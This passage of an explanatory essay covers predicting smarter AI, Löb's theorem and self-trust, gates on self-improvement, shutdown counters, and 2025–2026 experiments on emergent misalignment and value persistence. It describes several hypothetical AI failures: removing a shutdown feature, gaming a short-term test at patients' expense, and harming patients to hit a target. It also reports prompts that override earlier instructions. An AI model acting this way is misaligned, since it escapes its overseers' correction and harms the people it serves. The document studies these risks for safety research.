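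| Opponent's rating advantage | Opponent's chance of winning | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty about the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 4.9 bits |

It would be misleading just to compare 0.44 with 4.9. A game without draws has only two results, so the uncertainty about it could never be more than one bit. What matters is that the ratings have more than halved her uncertainty about the result while telling her nothing about the move. (A real club player could do better than a uniform guess, because many legal moves are obviously bad. But she would probably guess much the same moves for an opponent 400 points above her as for one 800 points above her, and she would still be surer of losing to the second.)

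Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to Kasparov's moves. Readers discuss this machine in the comments on *Expected Creative Surprises*. In any position, Yudkowsky is exactly as unsure of the machine's next move as he is of Kasparov's, yet he expects to do much better against the machine. If in each position he gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that are really blunders, the machine has about an 87 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. Kasparov avoids those moves because he can see what is wrong with them.

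So the prediction that Kasparov will win comes from knowing that he chooses his moves in order to win, not from the probabilities of the separate moves. For the same reason, if he makes a move that looks bad, his opponent should suspect that he has seen something good, whereas the same move from the random machine is probably just bad.

One reader pointed out that surprise alone is very little evidence of competence. Someone who plays at random is also hard to predict, and you can be fairly sure of beating him. A person watching a superintelligence do incomprehensible things would therefore need some other reason to think it was competent.

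The separation between predicting actions and predicting results depends on people's limited ability to calculate. Deep Blue's program and the position on the board largely settle what it will do, so a logically omniscient person, who could work out every consequence of what she knew, would know the moves as well as the result. Everyone else can be in a state of *Vingean uncertainty*, becoming less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome as the agent becomes more capable.

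Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing special about predicting a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. One said that nobody can calculate the path of a ball through a pinball machine, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Others replied that the ball tends to move downwards at each point, so we can predict where it will end up without supposing that it has a goal. Water does not flow a little way uphill in order to flow a long way down later, whereas a chess player may give up a queen to win the game.

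Another reader offered a better comparison, a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat compensates for changes in the weather. This comparison makes the inference less mysterious and suggests when the inference will fail. The thermostat won't keep the room at 20°C if the heater is too weak, and you can't predict the temperature if you don't know the setting.

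### What the prediction depends on

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he knows they will arrive at the airport. He doesn't need to know where they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, that she can plan a route, and that she knows the city well enough to follow it. In general, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal, have evidence that the agent is competent, and understand the domain it acts in.

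We usually judge competence by a track record. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. After AlphaGo's second win, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* how a game the machine went on to win could look evenly matched to human players. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated his analysis. Two or three wins had not been enough to distinguish superhuman play from very strong play with a weakness. The first superintelligence will have no track record at some of the tasks that matter most, such as deciding what to do with the world.

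Knowledge of the domain is harder to get outside games. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do, but she knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. She knows the rules of chess, and they limit the program's moves. A superintelligence that can use laboratories, markets and people has no such list of legal moves. Even if it achieves the result she predicted, it may use a method she never considered and would have objected to.

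In a very simple domain, people can predict a superintelligence's actions as well as its results. At noughts and crosses it could do no better than a bright child, and anyone who knows the best moves knows which ones it will choose from. Vingean uncertainty applies to harder domains where people can still recognise success but cannot work out the best way to achieve it.

### Three cases where it fails

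Suppose the club player's opponent is 400 points stronger but might be trying to lose on purpose. She thinks each goal is equally likely, and that the opponent has a 91 per cent chance of achieving either one. The probability that the opponent wins is then

$$0.5 \times 0.91 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.50.$$

The ratings no longer help her predict the result, and a stronger opponent would not change the probability. If she were 90 per cent sure that the opponent wanted to win, the probability would be 0.83. It would rise towards 0.90 as the opponent's skill increased, but never exceed it.

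This limit matters for Friendly AI because greater intelligence cannot make up for doubts about the goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that minds very good at predicting the world will tend to make similar predictions, because there is only one world to get right. Minds very good at steering the world can still steer it towards different destinations. Yudkowsky's hope in the 1990s that every superintelligence would find the same goal assumed that values converge as predictions do.

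We can predict a few things about a system even without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a large alien machine. They could guess from its superconducting cables that it moved electrical power efficiently, even though they had no idea what the power was for. Similarly, a superintelligence would probably collect energy whatever its goal was, so this prediction doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

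Rival agents pose a different problem. If Kasparov plays someone exactly as good as he is, his skill no longer helps anyone predict the winner. Similarly, a forecaster might know the exact goals of two rival superintelligences and still have no idea which would achieve its goals.

Game theory can sometimes predict results without predicting actions. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) considers agents learning about a world that contains other agents like themselves. It proves that agents that pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability, and act on it for a while, will end up close to a Nash equilibrium in any unknown world that a computer could simulate. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The result is purely theoretical, but the paper also shows that computers can approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

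But you may know that agents will reach an equilibrium without knowing which one. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium can also be bad for all the agents in it, as when two countries both build weapons, though each would prefer that neither had them. Knowing that all the agents have kind goals would help more, provided they were kind to the same people and agreed about what those people needed.

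The inference is also less useful when nobody can picture the best way to fulfil a goal. A chess player knows what checkmate looks like before the game begins. But if a city tells a superintelligence to eliminate traffic deaths, a forecaster can be confident that there will be none and still be unable to tell whether the city will have streets. A more capable superintelligence can reach more outcomes that satisfy the goal and that she has never thought of.

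Sometimes it may not even be clear what the goal refers to. In their *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both then researchers at MIRI, discuss an AI whose goal is to make diamond. The programmers define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the AI later adopts a theory of physics that doesn't describe the world in terms of atoms, it needs some way to identify diamond under the new theory. The same problem could arise with less simple concepts, such as "person" or "harm". This is close to Vinge's worry that merging minds would not fit the old frame of good and evil.

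Yudkowsky's answer therefore refutes the strong Event Horizon claim, since people can sometimes know the results of actions they could not have thought of. It does not show that they know enough about the results of a superintelligence's actions. To know enough, they would need a goal they understood, stated in a form that kept its meaning after the singularity, and an AI that continued to pursue it.

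### The problem inside the machine

The goal stability argument assumes that an AI can foresee how it would act after a change, but an AI cannot do this in detail if the change makes it much smarter. If it could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. The AI therefore has to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers let it play Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make.

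Soares and Fallenstein explain the difference by comparing a military drone with an artificial general. Programmers might use existing methods to verify that the drone will follow its rules of engagement. It would be much harder to verify a general that has to run an entire war, because its value lies in thinking of strategies that nobody foresaw.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Soares named reliable reasoning about smarter successors "Vingean reflection". According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an AI must reason about its successors "in abstract terms". For example, a hospital AI cannot prove that its successor will give penicillin to the patient in bed 12 and that she will recover. It needs to prove something like "every treatment the successor chooses will help the patient". Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped found, states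 the rule more formally. The successor's observations, internal states and actions should appear only inside quantifiers, terms such as "every" and "some".

The standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, is little help here. It leaves out the ignorance that makes the problem hard, because it assumes that the agent already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such an agent would know exactly what its successor's program would do.

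This difficulty also arises when an AI is not rewriting itself. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that an agent deciding whether to think for another minute has to judge whether its later conclusions will be worth having without knowing what they are, since it would not need the extra minute if it already knew them.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if an agent that has it will build only successors that also have it, so the property repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether trust in proofs could tile.

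Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The AI is considering building a smarter successor that would also need a proof of safety in T before acting.

1. The AI cannot list the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument that they will all be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will act only when T contains a proof that the action is safe.
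3. To conclude that the action really will be safe, it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
4. It must prove this principle in T, because that is the only system it trusts.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T can already prove φ itself.
6. So the AI can trust the successor's proof about a particular action only if T already proves that the action is safe. If T proved the principle for all sentences, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

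The AI cannot conclude that its own reasoning is sound, so it cannot infer that the successor's reasoning is sound from the fact that the successor thinks in the same way.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Logicians know how to construct a sentence ψ that refers to itself in such a way that T proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi).$$

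In words, ψ is equivalent to "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

- If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because a system of this kind can check its own proofs. Putting these together, it proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
- By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
- T can check that proof, so it proves □ψ. Since it has already proved □ψ → φ, it now proves φ.

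The theorem gives no reason to doubt T. Mathematicians who use ordinary arithmetic are confident that its theorems are true, and they may well be right. But an agent whose only standard is proof in T cannot justify the same confidence.

The problem also arises when a machine reasons about itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine considering a change to its source code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* asks why such an agent should believe that its continued existence is valuable. If it cannot trust its future conclusions, it has no proof that staying switched on will do any good.

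Each successor could avoid the obstacle by using a weaker system. A stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an AI using system 100 could approve a successor using system 99, which could approve one using system 98. The AI might get faster and more creative with each rewrite, but it would accept fewer proofs, and after 100 rewrites it could not weaken its system any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this weakening. Each gives an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

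These results solved a narrow problem. *Embedded Agency (2019)*, a later survey of the field, says that work on Vingean reflection had so far covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as satisficing. A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough, whereas a Friendly AI would presumably look for better ones.

MIRI used formal logic to try to expose problems in self-trust that a vaguer model might hide. It conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but called formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. In comments on MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published on its website, a MIRI researcher wrote that the AIs in question need be no more like theorem-provers than humans are.

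*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives this view some support. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle when the agents in them can reason about their own reasoning. Researchers in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics to model agents that have nothing to do with theorem-proving. The paper offers two alternatives that avoid the contradiction. But this is a result about models of agents, and it does not show that Löb's theorem would make a neural network hesitate to improve itself. A more likely danger is that the network would go ahead without good reason to trust the result.

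### Progress since 2013

An AI that reasons with probabilities can avoid the obstacle in its original form. It can be 99 per cent confident that its successor's conclusions are true without the complete certainty that leads to the contradiction. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013, but he did not prove that such an AI would preserve its properties.

Researchers first needed a theory of probability for agents that are not logically omniscient. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate why with a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. In standard probability theory, anyone who knows exactly how the machine works also knows which chute the ball will come out of. A real person might study the complete plans and still be unsure, because the machine is too complicated to follow.

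In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Someone who has not calculated the millionth digit of π should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10 per cent. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. They required that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and they gave an algorithm that meets this requirement.

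The algorithm gradually learns patterns among mathematical truths, often long before it can prove the individual cases. It also learns to trust its own later probabilities. Conditional on its later giving a statement a probability above 80 per cent, it now gives that statement a probability of roughly 80 per cent or more. Löb's theorem seemed to forbid this kind of trust, but this form is weak enough to be consistent.

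Logical induction is the largest advance on this part of the problem, but it does not solve Vingean reflection. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. The theory also shows only that a reasoner can trust the same algorithm after more thinking, while a seed AI would need to trust a redesigned mind. Because the theory is about beliefs, an AI could satisfy it perfectly while pursuing a terrible goal.

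Work on goals and decisions has been slower. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, a case the proof-based work had not covered. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received its evidence. Abstract results like these identify conditions under which agents keep their properties, but builders would still have to show that a real AI met those conditions.

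Computer scientists have built small systems that require proofs before they change themselves. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language that can modify its own interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions. A human or a language model proposes a change along with a proof, and a small trusted checker examines the proof. A change may add behaviour but must not alter existing behaviour.

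In one demonstration, the system accepted a change that gave meaning to expressions that use a number as an operation. The expression (2 3 4) then evaluated to 24, the product of the three numbers, while (+ 1 2) still evaluated to 3. The system refused a change that would have doubled every numerical answer, because no proof could show that it preserved the old behaviour. Programs can also change the rules for accepting changes, if the next level up approves.

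Amin compares this with Lenat's Eurisko, which had no such check. Her system is a considerable improvement and suggests that self-modification can be controlled. It works because the programmers can state exactly what has to stay the same. Nobody can yet state "patients should do well" that precisely, and proving that a successor preserves the wrong specification would not help.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can accept every genuine improvement to an AI and nothing else. The check, which the paper calls a "gate", is a program that examines a proposed new version of the AI and always answers yes or no. The proof constructs a new version that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a bad version or rejects a real improvement. The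 result holds even if the gate can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

The theorem rules out only a gate that is perfectly safe and also never misses an improvement. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change, and one that accepts only changes with a convincing proof may still allow plenty of progress. But a careful AI would have to give up some real improvements, which brings back Vinge's fear that safe machines would lose to less careful ones.

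Moser and colleagues also show that guarantees are possible if the gate only has to judge how a program performs within a fixed time and the number of proposals is limited, because it can then run them all. But the guarantee covers only the test. They construct a series of changes that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

A hospital AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it tests each new version of itself on a simulated month of patient care. One version prescribes stronger drugs, which raise one-month survival from 90 to 92 per cent but lower five-year survival from 70 to 68 per cent. The next version does the same again. The AI approves each version because it does better than the last on the one-month test, even though more patients die within five years.

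## What safety work is possible when the outcome cannot be foreseen

An engineer who cannot foresee the world after superintelligence still has to decide what to build this year. Yudkowsky gave practical advice on this in 2001, when he expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. The AI systems of 2026 get whatever values they have from training, and researchers can measure whether those values survive further training. The results bear on a newer disagreement over whether people should design an AI's goals in advance, correct them along the way, or refuse to build a superintelligence with present methods.

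### Preparing for a sudden takeoff

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky asked ordinary AI projects to prepare for the small chance that their program would improve itself past human level without warning. He called this "singularity-safing", with the motto "in case of Singularity, break glass". The AI would need to know where to look for more guidance and to avoid drastic action until it had found some, but it would not need a finished morality.

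Yudkowsky wanted projects to do this early because the timing of a takeoff would depend on an AI's computing power and its ability to rewrite its own code, not on how much it had learned about Friendliness. It might therefore be able to take off when its teachers were only halfway through. In that case, he wanted the AI to hold back until they caught up, which he called a "controlled ascent".

The simplest version was a counter. Suppose an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, and each evening a programmer confirms that it still looks sound. The counter tracks the improvements that nobody has confirmed:

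- At 10,000, the AI sends the programmers a warning.
- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls them in.
- At 51,000, it saves its work and shuts down.
- At 51,050, a separate piece of code shuts it down if it is still running.

The programmers could take a two-week holiday, since only 14,000 improvements would build up. But if the AI made 50,000 overnight, they would find it paused in the morning.

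Yudkowsky wanted the AI to agree with the pause, because an AI that could read its own code might mistake an unexplained shutdown feature for a bug and remove it. The programmers would therefore teach it that improving too much without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. In his example, the AI would value a further step of growth at +1,000 below the 50,000 limit, −100 between 50,000 and 51,000, and −10,000 above 51,000.

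He admitted that the counter would miss an AI that made a few enormous improvements instead of many small ones. But it needs little foresight, because the programmers only have to know the normal rate of change, not what the AI would do as a superintelligence. *SAHOO* (2026) applies a similar idea to current self-improving systems with a "Goal Drift Index", which combines measures of change in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. Such a measure can show that a system has changed, but people still have to judge whether the change is bad.

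Yudkowsky expected human correction to stop helping eventually. A superintelligence would come to understand its programmers well enough to predict anything they might type, so their messages would tell it nothing new. He called this point the "Bayesian Boundary". He hoped a Friendly AI would then act on the corrections it knew its programmers would have made for good reasons. But if its design left it unable to recognise some kind of mistake, no message could repair that, so the programmers had to fix the design before the AI reached the boundary.

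He asked less of companies than of the Singularity Institute, which was trying to build a seed AI and so had to give it as much Friendliness as the AI could use. A company that thought its AI might one day pass human level could add each structural feature of Friendliness one stage before the AI needed it, and teach the AI the 10 per cent of values that provided 90 per cent of the benefit. He recognised that a chief executive might not want a data-mining program that argued against layoffs.

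### The policy advice of 2001

Yudkowsky did not want governments to regulate AI. A law has to name features that a court can check, and he thought programmers could imitate such features without understanding their purpose. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code. Under such a law, programmers who didn't know how to organise code would write code that only looked organised. He also expected legislators to choose rules that sounded absolute, such as Asimov's Laws. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers having the most advanced projects.

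Yudkowsky was equally opposed to a ban. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up certain dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that even if most countries agreed, computing power would keep growing, bringing AI within reach of a country that had not agreed and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing which technology should arrive first and supporting its development. A ban achieves nothing until it has enough political support to pass, while each new supporter of a project can do some good immediately.

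He thought that people who refuse to accept any risk of extinction may choose a larger one. Suppose one policy, such as building a Friendly AI, carries a 20 per cent risk. A second policy has a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger completely, but if it fails the risk is 90 per cent. Someone who wants no risk at all may prefer the second policy, even though its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent.

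The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 20 per cent. Yudkowsky optimistically predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. But he also wrote that if computing power became plentiful enough, people could produce an AI by directed evolution without understanding how it worked. Making it Friendly might then take most of their effort, and a project that skipped this work would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, "but not a hundred".

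Modern training also uses enormous amounts of computing power to produce systems that their makers do not fully understand. Although it is not evolution, it is closer to this situation than to the hand-written AI he planned to build.

### What a designer can guarantee

By 2010 the Singularity Institute said openly that it could not promise a good outcome. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that designers could not guarantee the outcome of an agent's interactions with the world, but might be able to guarantee "what the agent is trying to do". For example, someone inspecting Deep Blue's program could not have told whether it would beat Kasparov, but might have been able to see that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

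Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted strong guarantees because an AI might make a million changes to its own code, one after another. An AI can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but if it ruins its own goals, it may have no reason to restore them. If each change has a one in ten million chance of doing this, the whole series has about a 10 per cent chance, and programmers are unlikely to find such a rare fault by testing. A proof could cover every case, and the group thought one might be possible because a computer chip carries out its instructions almost perfectly.

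A guarantee about what an AI is trying to do does not rule out disaster. An AI that tried to cure a disease might release a worse one by mistake. The goal itself might also be bad. As Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out, an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further and argued that unpredictability permanently limits safety. He turned the argument about predicting Deep Blue's moves into a proof. Anyone who could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions would be as intelligent as it was, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concluded that completely safe AI will always be impossible, although people "can still strive for Safer AI".

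Yampolskiy accepted that people can often predict the results of a smarter agent's actions, and can do better than chance even at predicting the actions themselves. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* restricts the claim to "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Such unpredictability limits safety only if the unpredicted actions would be dangerous. His best argument that they would be is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and most of them do harm along the way. If a hospital tells an AI to reduce infections on its wards, a forecaster may correctly predict that infections will fall without foreseeing that the AI will turn infected patients away.

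However, people can sometimes rule out a whole class of actions without predicting any particular one. A bank does not know what a customer will buy, but it knows she won't spend £600 today on a card with a daily limit of £500. Yampolskiy also cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. A programmer can still write one particular program and prove that it behaves well.

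How much people can rule out depends on how well they understand the area in which the AI acts. Yampolskiy repeats Arbital's example that chemists know the rules of their subject well enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will make gold from lead with ordinary reagents. His contrasting example is human psychology, which has many unknown pathways and which people have often found surprising ways to exploit. Surprises are therefore especially likely when an AI talks to people.

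*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that the more intelligent an AI becomes, the more precisely people have to predict its goals or actions. For example, a gardener who misunderstands "tidy up the garden" may spoil a hedge with shears but flatten the house with a bulldozer. If this is right, a rough understanding of an AI's goals that is good enough today may not be enough for its successor.

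### Goals in a trained network

Yudkowsky's 2001 design stored goals as explicit hypotheses that a programmer could read and correct. In a modern language model, no line of code states what the model should value. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, consists of about eight billion numbers, called weights, which together determine its output. A training program sets these weights, first adjusting them until the model is good at predicting text, and then adjusting them again to make the answers its developers prefer more likely. Developers who want to correct the model usually train it again, which can change its behaviour in ways they did not intend.

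The goal stability argument also does not apply to ordinary training, because an outside algorithm changes the weights and the model cannot reject the changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the formal results on goal preservation are for idealised agents. It is still an open question how such requirements hold up when systems built on language models are revised repeatedly.

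These differences make it harder to design goals in advance, but they don't necessarily rule out correcting an AI step by step. The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to write a perfect goal before starting. Developers can watch a weak system, fix its faults while they are still harmless, and apply what they learn to the next one. This works only if a correction changes what the developers meant to change and the change lasts, and researchers have tested both conditions.

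### Lessons that spread too far

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained a safety-trained language model on code with security flaws. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model may also give misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, which they had extracted from the model before this training. Two versions of this method reduced the rate to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

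Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to train a model on the bad financial advice without making it misaligned on other questions. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, but no schedule gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere for the same amount of learning. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad material, the more misaligned it became on other questions. They also trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated answers caused some.

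Yudkowsky wanted an AI to infer the general reasons behind its teachers' instructions. A network that is trained on bad financial advice and then behaves badly in general has also inferred a pattern from its training, but one that nobody intended. In the 2001 design, a programmer could have looked up what the AI had inferred. With a network, she usually has to test it on other subjects, and she may not think of the one that would reveal the problem.

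### Whether values last

Ordinary training can also weaken a model's values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, including models whose training data had contained the desired values from the beginning. All of them then did worse on tests of their values, although those with the values from the beginning still scored higher than the others. Attempts to trick the models into harmful answers succeeded about 2 per cent of the time before the chemistry training and between 20 and 60 per cent of the time after it.

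To repair this, the researchers mixed in just 3,000 examples from the original safety training, less than 5 per cent of the total, and the rate stayed at about 2 per cent. But developers can only do this for behaviour they already know they want to keep and have examples of.

The subject of the later training matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training in helpfulness weakened a model's learned compassion for animals, while training in programming did not. That result comes from one model with eight billion weights.

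Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran a more controlled test using American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that agreed with the Democratic answers at rates from 0 to 99 per cent, then tried to retrain each one to be neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, made all eleven models neutral if the new examples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimisation, which makes a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one, left more of the old preference in place, so a strongly partisan model became neutral only if a clear majority of the new examples favoured the other side. When the training included a kind of reinforcement learning, some versions did not become neutral with any mixture.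 So developers can remove a preference they dislike, but they may need a different method from the one that reliably instils a value.

Liu and colleagues also found that models with the same preference could differ greatly in how firmly they held it. The table covers models that favoured the Democratic answers after three stages of training, and gives the share of those answers that switched to the Republican one under two kinds of pressure.

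| Preference after the first stage | Switched when a prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions | Switched after further training on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that began as Republican hardly responded to the prompt, but further training reversed most of their answers. A developer who only asked the models for their opinions would see a Democratic preference in every row. She could not tell which ones would keep it. (Opinions on survey questions are much simpler than the goals of a seed AI, and these are small models.)

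### Passing values to other models

Companies often use one model to write training data for another, so a model's values might spread that way. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

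Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal and found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. With a medium-sized add-on, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but it was only 12.9 per cent when the student was tested without the standing instructions it had during training. The effect faded with much larger add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

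Liu and colleagues found a transfer of values that seems more general. They took pairs of teachers with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, academic knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion about a social group. They then trained smaller models from three families on the answers. In every combination they tried, the two students differed in the same direction as their teachers. The transfer to students might still depend on LoRA, because the check they describe with full training tested only how strongly a model picks up opinions from its own training data.

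If values do pass from one model to the next this way, good ones may survive without anyone deliberately adding them. Faults may survive too, and people reading the training data would see only correct answers to mathematics questions.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The closest experiment to Yudkowsky's seed AI involves models that change their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty prompt and tools to write, test and replace it. Each model had three runs with no goal, three in which he asked it to make itself happier, and three in which he asked it to make itself better, for a total of 54 runs.

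Two Claude models always stopped on their own eventually, but GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101. About 30 per cent of the words typically changed with each new version, but honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the values in the prompts. He also searched 134 prompts from the runs with no assigned goal for words about domination, deception and power-seeking, and found none.

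Other things did change. When Stroganov asked GPT-4o to make itself happier, by version 10 its prompts no longer mentioned that it was an AI. In one run, Grok-4 renamed itself "Lumen".

Stroganov's results are mild evidence that a system can keep its values through many revisions. But they cover only the text of the prompts, and a model may not behave as its prompt describes. The weights also stayed the same throughout, so the network that wrote each version could supply the same values every time. This setup is a little like Eurisko, whose programmers kept part of its code out of its reach. A seed AI would be able to change the network that writes the prompts.

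### The case for not building

Yudkowsky came to support the kind of ban he had opposed in 2001. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that companies grow AIs instead of designing them, and that training does not let them choose an AI's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour while an AI is weak. When the AI becomes powerful enough to have new options, those goals will lead it to act differently. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that provide the taste without the energy.

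Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast about the world after superintelligence doesn't require knowing an AI's plans. It rests on a point Yudkowsky and colleagues made in 2010, that people need scarce resources to survive and an AI may have other uses for those resources. If the forecast is right, people don't need to know which goal the AI ends up with, only that it is unlikely to be compatible with their survival.

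The experiments support part of this argument. They show that training can have broad, unintended effects and that a model's answers do not reveal how stable its values are, but they do not show that the result will be fatal. In several, researchers deliberately used bad data, and a small amount of the right training repaired some of the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that repair is possible only while people can still retrain the model, and that they may get no second chance with a superintelligence.

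Yudkowsky's old objections to a ban still apply, since some countries might refuse to take part and better methods might let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips. He and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor large collections of advanced chips, which would require more cooperation than he once thought humanity capable of.

The calculation he used in 2001 helps to explain the change. With a 20 per cent risk from building it, a ban that would probably fail looked foolish. If the risk is 95 per cent whoever builds it, a ban with a 5 per cent chance of working still lowers the risk to about 90 per cent. People who accept this reasoning can still disagree about the ban because they disagree about the 95 per cent estimate.

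### Company practice in 2026

The leading companies mostly correct their models step by step, guided by written principles. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for cases their instructions do not cover, but should still follow what people intend and accept human oversight. Yudkowsky had a similar reason in 2001 for wanting an AI to understand its makers' purposes and not just obey their orders.

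Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says the Spec also includes a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. By contrast, the Friendly AI of 2001 was not supposed to take orders from anyone once it matured.

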